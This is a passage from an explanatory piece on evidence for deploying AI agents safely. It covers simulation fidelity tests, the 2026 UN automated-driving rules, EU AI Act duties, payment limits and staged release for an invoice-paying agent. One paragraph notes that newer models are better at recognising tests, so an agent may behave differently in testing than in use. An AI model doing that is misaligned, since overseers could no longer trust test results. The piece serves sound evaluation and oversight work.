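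Invented scenarios reflect what their writers thought of, so the first premise is doubtful for most test suites. The invoice testers could check their suite by drawing 500 recent emails at random and asking the clerk to match each one with a scenario. If 20 emails have no match, the tests leave out about 4% of the agent's work. Testing on real conversations avoids this step, but Williams and colleagues argue that it mostly replaces the problem of coverage with the problems of drawing enough conversations and auditing them well enough to find the misbehaviour.

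To check the second premise, testers can repeat some scenarios with real tools or real people. They should include scenarios the agent passed in simulation, because any failures the simulator missed will be among them.

The third premise is harder to check before release, since the new agent has not done any real work. Testers can measure how differently the previous version behaved in tests and in use, and assume the gap is similar for the new one. This assumption is weak when the new model is better at recognising tests, as the newest models have tended to be.

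Testers can estimate how often the judge misses failures by planting some. They could take the records of 50 correct runs, change each so that the agent pays the wrong creditor, and count how many the judge flags. If it flags all 50, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 6% on the share of such failures it misses. The result applies only to the kind of failure they planted, so the clerk should also read some unaltered runs.

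The fifth premise is the easiest to satisfy, because testers can easily run more simulations. To claim with 95% confidence that the agent fails on at most one in 10,000 invoices, they need about 30,000 random runs without a failure. But a larger sample doesn't help satisfy any of the other premises.

Evidence for the last premise is available only after release. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks, which change what a car encounters. For the invoice agent, testers can compare emails from different months to see how quickly its work changes. They can also state that the claim lapses if the company changes the model, gives the agent a new tool or starts buying from another country.

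### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical test for the simulator itself, called Risk Estimation Fidelity. Testers estimate the failure rate once from real scenarios (θ̂ᵣ) and once from simulated ones (θ̂ₛ), using the same statistical method. They choose a tolerance ε and a confidence level 1 − α in advance. The simulator passes if

Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

In words, the two estimates must be within the tolerance of each other with at least the chosen confidence.

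Zhao and colleagues give an illustrative example in which a car drives 500 scenarios on real roads and has 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. In 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, it has 45, a rate of 2.25%. They set the tolerance at 2 percentage points and the confidence at 95%.

The observed difference is 1.15 points, which is within the tolerance. But both rates come from samples, so the difference is uncertain. Its standard error is

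√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088

or 0.88 points. For a normal distribution centred on the observed difference, the probability of a value within 2 points of zero is only 83%, so the simulator fails.

The testers then double the number of simulated scenarios. When this isn't enough, they improve the simulator and try again.

| Simulated test | Near misses | Rate | Probability of being within 2 points | Result |
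|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% | Fails |
| Original simulator, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% | Fails |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.90% | 95% | Passes |

Extra simulation helps little because about 86% of the variance in the first comparison comes from the 500 road scenarios. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability from 83% to 84%, and unlimited runs would have raised it to about 85%. The probability reached 91% mainly because the second batch of 2,000 runs happened to contain 57 near misses instead of the 45 expected at 2.25%.

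The improved simulator passes by a single near miss, since 57 in 2,000 would have failed. The original simulator's second batch had 57, so the example gives little evidence that the improvement made the difference. Testers who are allowed to keep adding runs or adjusting the simulator until it passes will also sometimes succeed by luck. They could reduce this risk by repeating the final test with new road scenarios.

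Zhao and colleagues next run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and find 1,415 near misses. The simulated rate is now 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval applies only to the simulated rate, which is still allowed to differ from the real rate by up to 2 points, nearly fourteen times the interval's margin of error. If the difference can go in either direction, the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5.0%.

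The 500 road scenarios alone give a 95% interval of 1.8% to 5.0%. On this reading, the 50,000 simulations added nothing to what the testers knew about the real rate. Only more road data would justify a much smaller tolerance. Even if the simulated rate matched the real one exactly, certifying a tolerance of half a percentage point would take about 5,000 road scenarios.

Simulation could provide stronger evidence for a deployment claim if the testers had independent reasons to trust the simulator, such as its use of well-tested physical models. Zhao and colleagues want to combine such reasons with the test results in a Bayesian argument, but they leave the method to future work.

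The test is least useful for rare failures. Suppose the invoice agent correctly handles 500 real invoices and 50,000 simulated ones, none involving a sold claim. Both failure rates are zero, so they agree perfectly, although the simulator leaves out the situation that matters. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small real sample will usually contain no rare failures, and that a simulator with the same gap may then pass the test. The normal approximation also stops working when failures are this rare. A tolerance of 2 percentage points would allow 200 bad payments per 10,000 invoices, so the invoice testers would need a tolerance relative to the failure rate, such as a factor of two.

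Simulated and real failure rates can also be similar when the failures themselves differ, as with the toy car, whose simulator missed every real failure and produced others that didn't occur in reality. The formula penalises a simulator equally for being too pessimistic or too optimistic, although Zhao and colleagues consider missed hazards far worse than false alarms. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to distrust either the simulator or the real sample, but passing it is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. Zhao and colleagues recommend repeating the test after release, as real results accumulate.

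### The UN rules for automated driving

Car makers will soon have to present this kind of argument to regulators. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules apply to systems that do all the driving within a defined operational design domain, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over.

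The rules consist of two texts with the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to make it law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records twelve votes for No. 26 and three abstentions. Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect in January 2027, but according to a United Nations notice (2026), it will not bind countries that have given notice that they disagree with it or do not intend to apply it.

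A manufacturer must show that its system is free from unreasonable safety risks and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer supports this claim, the strongest of the four, with a safety case (a structured argument in which evidence backs each claim) and a safety management system (the organisation's procedures for finding and controlling risks). The authority then reviews both.

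Simulation is one of three required kinds of evidence, along with track tests and real-road tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment requires manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. This requirement corresponds to the second premise, that the simulated environment responds as the real one would, and applies the idea that fidelity depends on purpose.

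The coverage requirements address the first premise. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes them paragraph by paragraph. Manufacturers must explain how they identify and generate scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random variation. They must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they use to judge coverage of the operational design domain. Assessors then check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. The case counts as robust only if the evidence "provides reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including conditions at and beyond the edge of the domain.

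Under these rules, a manufacturer can't report a large number of miles, real or simulated, and leave out what happened during them. Real-world testing is still one of the three kinds of evidence, so Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far when it summarises the rules as meaning that miles driven are not evidence.

The coverage rules apply only to "foreseeable" situations. A manufacturer chooses its own metric and target, so it can meet the target and still miss kinds of situation it didn't list. The rules rely more on monitoring after release to find these.

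Industry and consumer groups criticised the January draft for opposite reasons. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers, called the rules on simulation "extremely prescriptive" because they cover even the qualifications of people who work with the simulation tools. It also complained that the rules set no threshold for "sufficient" validation, and that testing might therefore never end. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, asked for independent assessment because it worried that safety cases might become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

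Both groups also pointed out that nobody has defined how to measure equivalence to a competent and careful human driver. Their agreement makes the criticism more credible because they want different things from the regulation. Without a measurable standard, an assessor can judge whether the argument is well made but not whether the car meets a particular level of safety. The drafters partly accepted this. A co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

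An authority can also carry out its own confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 that would allow some of these tests to be run in simulation if the tools suit the scenario. An assessor could then try many more situations than a track allows. But if the assessor used the manufacturer's simulator, both would miss the same failures.

### What has to happen after approval

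Manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles and report what goes wrong. Consumer Reports describes three levels of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that an injury could count once somebody needs "medical attention", which might include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that damage could count once a vehicle needs towing.

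These two thresholds would miss a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The periodic reports could still include such violations, but only if the manufacturer looks for them.

Consumer Reports also wants manufacturers to report how many miles their cars drive with the system switched on, because a number of crashes means little without it. Ten crashes in a million miles is a hundred times the crash rate of ten in a hundred million. Likewise, a company's report of ten bad payments by its agent means little without the number of invoices the agent handled.

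Crashes are rare, so regulators are also considering indicators that give earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) summarises a study of two such indicators that the European Commission presented in October 2026. The study used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

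A company can look for similar warning signs in an agent's work, although they are less obvious than a shrinking gap between two cars. It could count the payments that the clerk stops before they leave the bank, or the suppliers who call to ask about a missing payment. A rise in either number might reveal a problem before anyone loses money.

The UN forum is now working on a second phase of the rules, with new groups on implementation and on exchanging information about scenarios. Japan has proposed examining "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to deciding what to do. Japan is concerned that investigators can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, and that it is hard to reproduce the model's behaviour or establish the root cause of an accident. Testers of language-model agents already face largely the same difficulties, so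 the new rules may be more useful to them than the present ones.

### What AI developers have to show

The rules for AI models cover simulators in less detail. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. But it has no equivalent of the UN requirement to document the limits of each simulator. The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closer. Developers who sign it agree to make sure that their test results carry over to behaviour outside the test, and to explain why they consider the remaining serious risks acceptable.

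These duties concern large-scale dangers, as do the safety frameworks that AI developers have adopted themselves. These frameworks typically list dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. An agent that pays the wrong creditor is far below these thresholds, so a developer could follow its framework fully and still have no evidence about whether its agent pays invoices correctly.

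A system card can contain more relevant tests, but developers have much more freedom over what goes in it than a car maker has over a safety case. OpenAI has included forecasts from simulated deployment in some cards and relied on other tests in others. Williams and colleagues argue that publishing forecasts, and later how accurate they were, would make a developer's risk assessments more transparent. This would be stricter in one respect than the UN rules as described so far, because readers could compare a specific number with what happened.

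AI agents also differ from cars in how responsibility for safety is divided. A car maker combines the sensors, software and vehicle, specifies where the car may drive, and makes a safety case for that combination. A language model's developer doesn't know whether a customer will connect the model to a payment tool, a hospital database or a game. The customer knows this but can't inspect the model and may have no simulator, so neither company can make the whole safety case alone.

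The model's developer and the customer could divide the work of checking the premises. The developer can better investigate whether the model behaves differently in tests, because that may require access to the model's internal activity. The customer has the real emails, the real tools and a clerk who can recognise a sold claim. A useful system card would therefore list the kinds of agent the developer tested, the simulated tools they used, how often people checked the judge, and how accurate earlier forecasts were. The customer would still have to test the agent on its own invoices.

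### Making a narrower claim

If the evidence doesn't support releasing an agent with full access, the company can restrict its access and make a narrower claim. For example, it might give the invoice agent a payment tool that refuses any payment over €500 and any that would bring the month's total above €10,000. The company can then say that the agent will lose at most €10,000 a month through wrong payments, whatever emails it receives and whatever the model does.

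This claim depends on almost none of the six premises, because the limit is in an ordinary program that engineers can check. Waymo similarly narrowed its claim when it kept its cars off faster roads at risk of flooding while it had no fix. The limit covers only one kind of loss, so the agent might still leave a debt unpaid and cause a lawsuit that costs far more than €10,000.

A staged release gives the agent more permissions as evidence accumulates. In the first stage, the agent could prepare payments without sending them, while the clerk works as before and doesn't see what it prepared. Any difference between their payments means at least one of them made a mistake. If the clerk saw the agent's version first, she might simply approve it, and the comparison would be much less useful. In later stages, the agent could pay small bills from established suppliers, then larger ones.

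Each stage supports a claim only about its own conditions. If the agent has paid 3,000 bills under €500 without a mistake, the company has learned little about €4,000 bills, which may need different documents and come from different suppliers. Months without an incident can also mislead if mistakes take time to appear. If a complaint from a finance company can take two months to arrive, the company using the agent should wait at least that long before treating the payments as correct.

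The main objection to staged release is that real people encounter the failures first, and some of them never consented. Families in Austin whose children rode school buses had not agreed to test Waymo's software, and a finance company cannot control whether its debtor uses an AI agent.

The size of the benefit depends on how the developer organises the first stage. Suppose 1 invoice in 20,000 involves a sold claim, and the agent always pays it incorrectly. If 5,000 companies adopt the agent at once and each handles 10,000 invoices a year, they will make 2,500 incorrect payments in the first year. At €4,000 each, the total is €10 million.

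If one company tries the agent first, it has only a 14% chance of encountering a sold claim in 3,000 invoices. If twenty companies try it with 3,000 invoices each, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them encounters a sold claim. On average, the twenty companies would make three wrong payments, totaling €12,000. The developer could agree beforehand to compensate them, and then repair the agent before the other 4,980 companies start using it.

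This works only if somebody notices the wrong payments, reports them and connects them with the letters. Otherwise the twenty companies bear the losses and nobody else benefits. A very small first stage exposes fewer people but may miss the problem, which then appears after full release. So a developer should base the size of a stage on the rarest failure it needs to detect, and say which rarer failures the stage would probably miss.

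The objection is strongest when a single failure would do permanent damage. Compensation can cover a mistaken €4,000 payment, but it can't restore the only copy of a company's accounts or undo an injury. A small first stage makes such harm less likely but doesn't make it acceptable. The company should withhold permission for actions that could cause it, or make those actions reversible, for example by keeping a backup that the agent can't change.
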